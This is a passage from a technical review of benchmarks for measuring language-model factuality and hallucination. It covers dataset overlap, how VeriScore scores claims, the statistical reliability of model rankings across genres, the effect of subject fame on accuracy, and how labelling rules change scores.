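Counting datasets by name overstates how varied the evidence is. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 73 papers on SMOTE, a method for generating extra examples of rare categories. The papers used 775 datasets, but the review grouped them by source instead of by name and found only 491 families. Half of all uses fell on 41 of these families. One dataset about the bacterium *E. coli* appeared under its own name in 29 papers, but 42 papers used some version of it. Two yeast datasets with different names contained the same 51 examples of the rare category.

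Grouping by family would also merge many of the sets that researchers use to study truthfulness.

| Test set | Where its material comes from |
|---|---|
| HaluEval, question-answering part | HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts |
| RAGTruth, question-answering part | MS MARCO, a collection of web searches |
| Dolly, part with supplied documents | MS MARCO |
| TRIVIA+ | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO and two other sets |
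| AmbigQA | Natural Questions |
| HalluEntity | The ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study |

TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, has new labels and model answers, but its questions come from the standard datasets. Testing a detector on TriviaQA and then on TRIVIA+ therefore does not test it on an entirely new population of questions.

The effect of a shared source depends on what each dataset takes from it. RAGTruth collected new answers from six models and had people label them, so a mistake in MS MARCO's answer key would not necessarily carry over. RAGTruth would still inherit the limits of MS MARCO's questions, which cover only what people type into a search engine. HalluEntity depends more heavily on its source because it kept the original verdicts, so a wrong one from 2023 could survive unless a later checker noticed it.

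Eleven papers in the SMOTE review compared a new method with SMOTE on several versions of the same source. Results on versions from one source were not especially likely to agree on whether the new method won, but they tended to agree on the size of the margin. If truthfulness tests behave similarly, related datasets would be most misleading about how large an improvement is. That is very uncertain, because the SMOTE papers test methods for classifying rows of data and do not involve language models.

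Wikipedia is the most common shared source of evidence. It supplies the passages in Natural Questions and the evidence for FActScore and FEVER. FEVER is a collection of about 145,000 claims, which *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (2025) uses alongside HaluEval and TruthfulQA. WikiBio, another test made from biographies, uses 238 articles from the longest fifth of those on Wikipedia. Long articles tend to be about well-documented subjects, so WikiBio leaves out most of the obscure people that models make the most mistakes about.

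Bang and colleagues deliberately kept Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data because they define hallucination in terms of conflict with that data. This suits their purpose, but Wikipedia is a poor guide to how models perform on subjects it barely covers, such as a company's internal procedures or last week's local news, and another Wikipedia-based test would not fill that gap.

### Each subfield has its own favourite

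Researchers who estimate a model's uncertainty mostly test it with short questions rather than biographies. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this "a standard setting" and uses 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from a set of maths problems. It uses biographies only for long answers, where they are its only test.

Summaries are the most common genre among datasets in which people have marked the exact words that are wrong. Huang and Lane pooled the available datasets of this kind, which gave them 6,461 examples.

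| Kind of text | Examples | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3,640 | 56.3% |
| Descriptions of structured data | 900 | 13.9% |
| Answers based on a supplied text | 875 | 13.5% |
| Translations | 479 | 7.4% |
| Answers to open questions | 415 | 6.4% |
| Biographies | 152 | 2.4% |

These are shares of labelled examples. They are a poor measure of how often researchers use each genre, because a small dataset can appear in many papers while a large one goes unused.

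The pool is also less varied than its six source datasets suggest. RAGTruth supplies 41% of the examples, a 2021 dataset by Zhou and colleagues supplies another 38%, and all 152 biographies come from HalluEntity. Most of the Zhou examples are summaries adapted from the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues. The systems behind the Zhou examples date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT, although Huang and Lane describe the text in their pool as the work of modern language models.

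Annotators marked an average of 46.6% of the words in the older Zhou summaries as hallucinated, compared with 3.0% in the RAGTruth summaries. Huang and Lane attribute such differences partly to the models and partly to the instructions the annotators received. A detector that flags almost everything would seem to work fairly well on the Zhou set and be useless on the RAGTruth set, even though both contain only summaries.

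## Do results on biographies predict results on other subjects?

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) tested whether biographies can stand in for other long answers by comparing the rankings of 16 models across six genres of writing. The results suggest that biographies separate strong models from weak ones fairly well, but are a poor guide to which of two models of similar quality will do better on another kind of text.

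### Cutting claims out of other kinds of text

Song and colleagues first had to build a new scoring tool because FActScore, which was made for biographies, worked badly on other subjects. FActScore splits text into claims but leaves pronouns in place. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game." That does little harm if the checker uses only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, but in a web search, nothing in the sentence identifies him.

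The tool also turns every statement into a claim, including those that nobody can check. Biographies contain few of these, but explanations contain many comparisons, pieces of advice and examples. One answer in the study compared betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. If a tool extracts this figure of speech as a claim and finds no evidence for it, the model's score falls.

Wei and colleagues meant SAFE, a scorer they released earlier in 2024, to work on other subjects, though they tested it only on biographies. SAFE adds steps to replace vague references and discard irrelevant claims, but keeps FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged. Song and colleagues found that it split one statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." Such splitting gives a single fact extra weight in the score.

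Their own tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and that evidence could plausibly support or refute. It skips opinions, advice, fiction and personal stories. A language model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" with a name. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts from eight datasets, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore because the researchers left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, though they say this check also removes good claims.

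The number of checkable claims per sentence varies greatly by genre. VeriScore found 2.08 in biographies written by GPT-4, 1.71 in its explanations for lay readers, 0.92 in its replies to ordinary chatbot requests and 0.03 in its short stories.

Claims from explanations are also longer. In samples of 200, claims from biographies averaged 7 words and claims from lay explanations averaged 12. The extra words often state a connection between facts that a shorter claim would omit. For example, one answer said that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A checker might confirm the victory and the reputation but find no evidence that the first solidified the second.

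Partly for this reason, many claims remain unresolved. When annotators compared 320 claims with Google results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. The researchers investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims further and could settle only two, one of them weakly. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported. A low score on explanations may therefore mean that the claims are hard to look up, and the share that is false could be much smaller than the share counted as unsupported.

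### A score that favours long answers

VeriScore uses F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced with SAFE. Like the F1 score in *FactCorrector*, it combines factual precision with a recall equal to the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. Song and colleagues set K for each genre to the median number of claims per answer across all the models, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. A model's VeriScore for a genre is the average F1@K of its answers.

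Suppose one biography makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 40, of which 26 are supported. If K is 26, the first has perfect precision but a recall of 0.38, so it scores 0.56. The second has a precision of 0.65 and full recall, so it scores 0.79 despite its 14 unsupported claims. An answer with no supported claims, including a refusal, scores 0, whereas FActScore excludes refusals.

Response length affected the scores. Two versions of GPT-3.5 had average VeriScores of 56.0 and 43.5 out of 100 across the six genres, and Song and colleagues attribute the gap to length, since the lower-scoring version wrote about half as many sentences. On a separate set of short questions, GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%) but a lower VeriScore because it wrote less. When the ranking of two models changes from one genre to another, the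 cause may be a difference in how much they write.

### Sixteen models on six genres

The biography prompts came from the FActScore study. Two other sets came from the Reddit forums ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations, and AskHistorians. ShareGPT consists of requests that people made to ChatGPT and then shared. The researchers made FreshBooks themselves. In it, models had to continue paragraphs from 20 non-fiction books published in 2023 and 2024.

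The sixth set was LongFact, which Wei and colleagues released alongside SAFE. GPT-4 wrote its 2,280 prompts about specific objects and general concepts across 38 topics. Researchers still use it widely as an alternative to biographies. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the expected answers as at least several paragraphs long. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses 200 of the prompts, spread across the topics, and checks the answers against Google Search.

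Song and colleagues used 50 prompts per genre. Grading 400 GPT-4o answers with OpenAI's models had cost them $1,038, so they trained two small open models to extract and check the claims instead. The table gives the scores of seven of the 16 models.

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | AskHistorians | ELI5 | ShareGPT | FreshBooks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 86.7 | 61.4 | 71.7 | 51.5 | 70.9 | 66.5 |
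| Claude 3 Opus | 52.7 | 83.6 | 49.8 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 47.6 | 78.0 | 51.1 | 64.9 | 51.4 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37.6 | 80.7 | 40.7 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 59.3 | 54.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 30.0 | 72.0 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 54.8 | 52.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 14.1 | 70.3 | 45.2 | 57.9 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 4.6 | 60.7 | 17.8 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 25.1 | 27.4 |
| *Mean of all 16* | 35.8 | 74.2 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 52.0 |

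GPT-4o leads in five genres and Gemma 2B is last in five, so the top and bottom of the ranking are fairly stable, but the middle is less so. Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model, scored 14.1 on biographies compared with 37.6 for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it was slightly ahead on ELI5 (57.9 to 56.2) and further ahead on AskHistorians. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored highest of all 16 models on ShareGPT, although it trailed GPT-4o by 27 points on biographies.

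Some of these reversals are probably noise. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 50 answers has a standard error of 2.8, which is more than Qwen's lead on ELI5.

### How much one genre can tell

The full table allows an estimate of how far a ranking from one genre would carry over to another. Each score is treated as a sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + genre effect + remainder

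The model effect is how much better or worse a model is than the others across all genres. The genre effect is how much easier or harder a genre is for every model. The remainder is what these two effects don't explain, including sampling error and results such as Qwen's unusually poor biographies.

The variance of the remainder is about 30. The 16 model averages have a variance of 101, but this includes a sixth of the remainder's variance, about 5, because each average covers six genres. Subtracting that leaves a variance of 96 between models. The same correction for the genre averages, which each cover 16 models, subtracts a sixteenth of the remainder's variance and leaves 168 between genres.

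If M, G and E are the variances for models, genres and the remainder, a test with n genres has these reliabilities:

for rankings: M / (M + E/n)

for absolute scores: M / (M + (G + E)/n)

The first formula leaves out G because a harder genre lowers every model's score equally, without changing their ranking. With one genre, the ranking reliability is 96 / (96 + 30), or 0.76, which is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores on two randomly chosen genres. The absolute reliability is only 0.33, so about two-thirds of the variation in single scores comes from something other than the model's general quality.

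Much of the 0.76 comes from including models as weak as Gemma 2B. The result is quite different for the eight models with averages between 50 and 62.

| | All 16 models | Eight middle models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models (M) | 96 | 8 |
| Variance between genres (G) | 168 | 159 |
| Remainder (E) | 30 | 15 |
| Ranking reliability, one genre | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Ranking reliability, six genres | 0.95 | 0.76 |
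| Absolute reliability, one genre | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Testing these eight models on six genres gives about the same reliability as testing the full set on one. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 for the eight would take about 17 genres. If the remainders follow a bell curve, a model in this group that is truly 3 points better than another would still score lower than it in about 29% of genres. In the full set, a model with a 20-point advantage would score lower in about 0.5% of genres.

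The calculation treats all six genres alike, but biography scores are the most spread out, with a standard deviation of 16 points across the 16 models, compared with 7 on ShareGPT. To show how well biographies in particular predict results on other genres, the table below counts the pairs of models in which the one ahead on biographies falls behind on another genre.

| Compared with | Pairs reversed, all 16 models (of 120) | Pairs reversed, eight middle models (of 28) |
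|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 21 | 10 |
| ELI5 | 18 | 5 |
| AskHistorians | 22 | 8 |
| FreshBooks | 26 | 8 |
| ShareGPT | 36 | 15 |
| Average of these five | 14 | 3 |

Ranking the eight middle models by their results on biographies put a third of the pairs in the wrong order for a typical other genre, and just over half for ShareGPT, which is no better than chance. But the ranking was a good guide to the average of the other five genres, reversing only 3 of 28 pairs. The variance calculation predicts about nine reversals, so biographies may be a better test than most, though with eight models this could easily be luck. On this evidence, biographies seem reasonable for a rough overall ranking, but someone choosing between two similar models for a particular kind of work should test them on that work.

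More prompts would help somewhat. If scores for single answers vary by 20 points, sampling error could account for up to 8 of the 15 points of remaining variance among the middle models. Larger samples would reduce that error but not any real differences in what each model is good at.

### The case that rankings carry over

Research on image recognition is more encouraging. In the 2010s, researchers compared image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected photographs. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On one version of the new test, none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place.

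In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried a much larger change. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet from different categories, choosing web images by their captions with no human labelling, and trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. The best accuracy was about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet results support claims about which model is better much more firmly than claims about error rates on other datasets.

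The VeriScore table partly fits this pattern, since its rankings are far more reliable than its absolute scores. But the nine designs in *ImageNot* span a decade of progress, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022, and differences that large should persist on different data. The 2019 study compared models with similar performance, but its new photographs came from the same website and categories as the old ones. Neither study shows that models with similar performance keep the same ranking on very different material.

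Developers train language models on different text, so one model may have seen far more material resembling a given test than another has. Salaudeen and Hardt avoided this problem by training every design on the same data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the effect with 61 language models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For the models as released, tau averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. In VeriScore, the ranking on biographies agreed with the ranking on each other genre on an average of 79% of pairs.

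Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to a tau of 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks ranked 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. One of the largest changes was for the open version of Natural Questions, a standard dataset in hallucination research. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23, not far above chance, to 0.74.

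This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks reflects preparation for particular tests, and that models differ less in their underlying strengths than raw scores imply. That is good news for a developer who plans to adapt a model to one task, but it matters less to someone using a chatbot as released, with its uneven preparation. Also, none of the 24 benchmarks required long factual answers.

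Hardt makes a similar distinction in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He describes rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, but warns that the stability they had in the ImageNet era does not extend to tests that combine many language tasks. Adding a few weak models to such a test can change the order of the top models.

Agreement between tests can also come from the way they are scored. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Model rankings mostly agreed across tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities, but often did not agree across safety tests with the same stated aim. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared aim did. Tests in which a language model graded free-written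 answers formed a separate group.

VeriScore uses the same claim extractor, checker and formula for all six genres. Part of the agreement between genres may therefore come from the scoring, for instance because models that write longer answers score higher in every genre. If so, 0.76 is too high an estimate of how well a biography ranking would predict results on a test scored differently.

*BenchBrowser* (2026) searches existing benchmarks for questions relevant to a given use. Model rankings were stable across smaller samples from a single benchmark, but they often agreed much less with rankings based on the questions the search found for the same use. That agreement was sometimes close to zero or negative.

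### Do newer models change places by subject?

The models in the VeriScore study are now more than two years old. The broadest later comparison by subject is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which tested 36 models, without access to search, on 6,000 difficult questions covering 42 topics in six domains. The questions need short, exact answers. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Admitting ignorance doesn't change the score, so a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth.

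Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. The leader changed with the subject.

| Domain | Leading model |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

The rankings also changed lower down. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field.

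This is reasonable advice, but some of the changes at the top may be due to chance. The domains average 1,000 questions each. In a domain of that size, a model that answers 36% correctly and 31% wrongly, about the rates that Claude's overall score implies, would have a margin of error of roughly 5 points. The top three models were within 5 points of each other overall, so a different selection of questions could have produced different leaders. A move of nine places is less likely to be due to chance, though a few points can move a model several places where scores are close together.

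The ranking also depends on how much the test penalizes wrong answers. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, compared with 36% for Claude. They ranked below Claude because they more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrongly, which gives it a score of about −10. If the test deducted 0.4 points for a wrong answer instead of a full point, Claude and Grok would score about the same.

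Language can also change how models rank. *MAD-Fact* (2025), which scores long answers by having several language models debate them, found that Chinese models had a clear advantage when the answers were in Chinese. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with human judgments, but the reported p-value of 0.036 implies that the correlation was calculated from only about nine data points.

Absolute scores vary even more between recent tests than between the VeriScore genres. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) applied a FActScore-style measure to 8,573 questions drawn from biomedical papers, and GPT-4o's answers were 94% accurate. On FACTORY, a newer set of human-checked prompts, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports scores of about 40% for the best models. FACTORY's prompts were chosen for their difficulty, and the two tests check claims in different ways, so this gap doesn't mean that models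 know medicine better than other subjects.

Selecting difficult prompts can also affect rankings. FactBench takes real requests from chatbot users and keeps those on which a group of models hallucinated most. This puts the models in that group at a disadvantage against newer models, which may fail on requests that the filter removed.

Among these newer tests, AA-Omniscience covers many subjects but only in short answers. Bang and colleagues use short questions, tasks that need long answers, and questions about things that don't exist. FACTS Grounding, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), asks for long answers based on supplied documents from fields such as finance, medicine and law, so it measures faithfulness to those documents. A model that does best at answering short legal questions from memory could still be worse than others at explaining a contract it is given.

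## How does the fame of the people and things asked about change the result?

In the 2023 FActScore study, Wikipedia supported about 80% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies of the best-known people, but only 16% of those in its biographies of the least known. That drop is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the three systems. PerplexityAI could search the web, but its score still fell by half between these groups, and by 64% when Min and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of claims.

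The study measured each person's fame by the larger of two counts, mentions of the person in Wikipedia and views of the person's own page. Either count could be too low if software failed to match a mention or page title to the right person. The five groups ranged from people with values below 100 to people with values of 100,000 or more. The study describes these values as frequencies in the models' training text, but they are only a stand-in, since OpenAI does not publish that text.

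### Why obscure subjects produce errors

The obvious explanation is that a model learns a fact better the more often the fact appears in its training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using models with public training data. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "Where was Dante born?" On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% with about 10 such documents to over 55% with about 10,000. The counts are rough because a document can mention both without stating the fact. Of 300 documents they read, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of the information needed.

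People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost few, which the model mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that frequency in training text causes much of the effect.

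The fame of a subject only roughly indicates how often a particular fact about it appears in training text. When a question's subject and answer occurred together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted accuracy. A model can therefore be unreliable on an obscure fact about a famous person. This may partly explain why biographies get less accurate as they go on. Min and colleagues suggest that biographies open with details such as nationality and profession, which training text repeats most often.

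### Where search helps and where it hurts

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built the PopQA dataset to study fame directly. They drew facts of 16 types from Wikidata, turned them into about 14,000 questions with fixed templates such as "Who was the director of…?", and measured each subject's fame by its monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, GPT-3 and two open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored between 15% and 19%. Fame made little difference to questions about which country something is in, probably because the subject's name often reveals the country.

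The researchers then gave GPT-3 one Wikipedia paragraph, chosen by a search program, with each question. This changed 17% of all its answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 7 points. Since GPT-3 had answered only 34% correctly without the paragraph in this comparison, it lost nearly three in ten of its correct answers. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where GPT-3 became right, but in only 14% of those where it became wrong.

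Search helped mostly on obscure subjects, while on famous ones it made little difference or lowered accuracy. Mallen and colleagues therefore used search only for subjects below a certain number of page views. The best version of this method reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all subjects alike.

When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each Natural Questions item, the models went from being less accurate on rare facts than on common ones to being more accurate. With an ordinary search program, which sometimes found the wrong passage, the models still improved most on rare facts.

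Min and colleagues pointed out that their result for PerplexityAI conflicts with these findings. The conflict probably arose partly because the GPT-Neo models received a passage known to contain the answer, whereas PerplexityAI had to find its own sources on the open web. It sometimes found the wrong ones, and about a quarter of its biographies contained sentences that had nothing to do with the person. An obscure person is more likely to share a name with somebody better known, so these mistakes probably lowered scores most for obscure people.

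A biography also needs many more facts than a short answer does. PerplexityAI made about 41 claims per biography, and there may not be that many facts online about a minor politician. Search can therefore work well for short questions about obscure people without making their biographies reliable. Some of the claims counted as unsupported may also have been true but missing from Wikipedia.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

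The early forecasts were gloomy. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues did see improvement on rare facts, but extending the trend suggested that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, about six million times its actual size, to match people on them. (Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵.)

Models have since improved far more on obscure facts than those forecasts implied. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on little-known facts that can have more than one verified answer. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions for which a model recalled no verified answer fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion. The largest model still gave all the verified answers to only 32% of the questions. Turning on reasoning, where a model works through intermediate steps before answering, raised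 complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6-Sol. But reasoning sometimes led a model to treat one account as the consensus and leave out another.

Newer models often store a rare fact but fail to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that leads up to it in the article. It counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered four questions, two asking for the fact directly and two in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which band played its first gig at that club.

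By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. The share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between famous and obscure facts, but the share recalled often differed by more than 25. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning helped most with obscure facts and reverse questions. The storage figures may be somewhat high, because the preceding text can help a model guess. The standard for knowing a fact is strict, since a model that fails one of the four questions does not meet it.

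When smaller models are confidently wrong, they seem to rank the true answer much lower if it is rare. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined high-confidence errors by two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and ranked every possible first word or word fragment by the probability the model gave it. The true answer typically ranked fifth or sixth on TriviaQA, but on PopQA its median rank was 16 for one model and 42 for the other.

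A model can give a larger share of the known facts (higher recall) without its statements becoming more accurate (higher factual precision). *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared three models on 600 entities from Wikidata, 200 at each of three levels of fame.

| | Least known | Middle | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
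| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4's precision fell by less than 4 points from the best-known entities to the least known, while ChatGPT's fell by 64 points in 2023. GPT-5.4's recall fell by more than a third, so fame now seems to affect how much the model can say about an entity more than how often it is wrong. But the two tests are not equivalent. *Beyond Questions* measured fame by the number of Wikidata statements about an entity, and it started from a random sample, so even its best-known group probably includes many things that few people have heard of.

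Other results suggest that the gap persists. *ShadowBench* (2026) asks questions that hide the name of their subject. The strongest models did better on popular subjects in every category, and this advantage grew with model size. The evidence about search is only indirect. Zhao and colleagues ran their 2026 biography tests without search because current models made too few errors when they could use tools. They did not report whether the errors that remained with tools were mainly about obscure people.

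### Beyond facts about people and places

Fame also predicts errors in academic references. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and others with fewer than 50. An automated system checked the title, authors, year and other details of almost 9,000 references. For the 16 models in the main analysis, they fitted this curve:

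quality = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of published works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. P and S explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler straight-line fit, ten times as many published works raised quality by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among Llama models, ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22.

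The curve could explain why some studies find that larger models widen the gap between popular and obscure topics and others find that they narrow it. The effect of a tenfold increase in S is roughly β × quality × (1 − quality). This is largest when quality is 0.5, and about a fifth as large when quality is 0.05 or 0.95. A weak model fails on nearly everything, so fame makes little difference. As models improve, they get better at popular topics first, which widens the gap, and then at obscure ones, which narrows it. It is unclear whether this also holds for biographies, because the fit covers only references, and each model chose which works to list.

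Reasoning about obscure things is less reliable too. *CoLoTa* (2025) introduced common-sense questions about little-known entities, and *CommonWhy* (2026) extended the approach to questions about causes, such as why somebody who died in 1850 never flew in an aeroplane. *CommonWhy* used the same common-sense rules for famous and obscure entities, so that only fame differed, and models did worse on the obscure ones. Even answers judged correct contained false claims, especially about obscure entities. The cause may still be missing facts, since a model that doesn't know when the person died can't apply the rule.

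### The same model can score 48% or 77%

Because accuracy depends so much on fame, a test's overall score depends on which subjects it includes. Suppose model A scores 80% on famous people and 16% on obscure ones, as ChatGPT did at the two extremes. Its overall score is 48% if half the people are famous and 76.8% if 95% are. The mix can also decide which model scores higher. If model B scores 70% on famous people and 40% on obscure ones, it beats A on the even mix, with 55%, but falls behind on the mostly famous one, with 68.5%.

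| Share of famous people in the test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% | 41.5% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| 95% | 76.8% | 68.5% |

Model A leads only when more than about 71% of the people asked about are famous. Each ranking is correct only for a particular mix of famous and less famous people.

No mix of famous and obscure subjects is neutral. A random sample from Wikidata consists mostly of obscure entities, while people more often search for famous ones. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA partly because popular subjects dominate Natural Questions. The FActScore sample is spread evenly across levels of fame, which is useful for comparing the levels, but ChatGPT's overall score of 58.3% therefore does not estimate how accurate its biographies are for ordinary users. A factuality score means little unless the researchers also report the mix of subjects and, preferably, a separate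 score for each level of fame.

### Refusals on obscure subjects

Older models rarely refused to answer, even about people who did not exist. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for lists, such as the manga drawn by a made-up artist. The Pythia models never declined. Those with under a billion parameters mostly repeated themselves and invented about 15% of their answers, while larger ones invented over 30%.

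Many later models decline to answer instead, which can change a score as much as a gain in knowledge would. FActScore excludes refusals, so if model A refused half of the questions about obscure people, its score on an even mix would rise from 48% to 58.7%.

Refusals also lead dataset builders to avoid obscure subjects. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used landmark US decisions for their legal prompts because they found that models often refused to discuss less famous court cases, and a refusal contains few claims for a detector to learn from. Zhao and colleagues left out subjects with short Wikipedia pages, even from a set of little-known entities, so that labellers would have enough evidence. Both choices are reasonable, but a detector built or tested on such data may work less well on subjects that little has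 been written about.

### Detecting obscurity instead of falsehood

When false claims are concentrated among obscure subjects, a detector can do well by recognizing obscure subjects. Suppose 20 of 100 claims about famous people are false, and 84 of 100 claims about obscure people are false. A detector that flags every claim about an obscure person, whatever it says, catches 84 of the 104 false claims (81%) and correctly passes 80 of the 96 true ones (83%). For a detector with only two possible scores, AUROC is the average of these two rates, here 0.82. Among claims about equally famous people, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

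Detectors have access to signals that could work this way. Obeso and colleagues describe earlier research that found patterns in models' activations that indicate whether the model has information about an entity and help determine whether it answers or declines. A probe that picked up such a pattern could appear to recognize false statements.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) examined two other common signals, whether a model gives the same answer each time and how much probability it assigns to the words. Three models answered 500 PopQA questions. For subjects with at most 100 monthly page views, 38% to 50% of answers were inconsistent and had low probability, which was the most common pattern. For subjects with at least 10,000 views, 53% to 87% of answers were consistent and had high probability.

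These shares include both correct and incorrect answers, so they show that the signals vary with fame, but not that detectors rely on fame alone. The evidence on famous subjects is also limited, because there were only 45 of them. For two of the three models, results did not differ clearly between famous and moderately known subjects.

In the same data, about 30% of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the most obscure subjects were consistent and had high probability, so a detector that relies on these signals would fail there. Chauhan suggests that the models sometimes repeated a common guess, such as "politician" for an unknown person's occupation.

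The best detectors scored higher on PopQA than on TriviaQA for GPT-4o (0.80 against 0.68) and Gemini (0.79 against 0.67). The people and things in PopQA's questions vary widely in fame, which may have helped. But for Llama-3-8B the best detectors scored lower on PopQA (0.77 against 0.84), so fame can't be the whole explanation.

A more direct test would calculate AUROC separately for subjects with similar page views, or among the claims within a single biography, where the subject's fame is constant. A detector that only recognizes obscurity would fall to about 0.5. It might still be useful for deciding when a chatbot should search, which is how Mallen and colleagues used page views. But it would miss popular myths about famous subjects, and it could not separate true from false claims in a company's internal documents, where every subject is obscure.

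## How much does the verdict depend on who labels the answers, and by what rules?

Labelling rules can change a model's score severalfold, even when the questions and answers stay the same. *The Illusion of Progress* tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on questions from Natural Questions. A program that compared the words of each answer with the answer key marked 7.8% of the answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini, judging the same answers by meaning, marked 39.0% correct.

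Every part of a labelling scheme, from the unit being labelled to the choice of labeller, can change the score, and some parts also change which model or detector scores highest.

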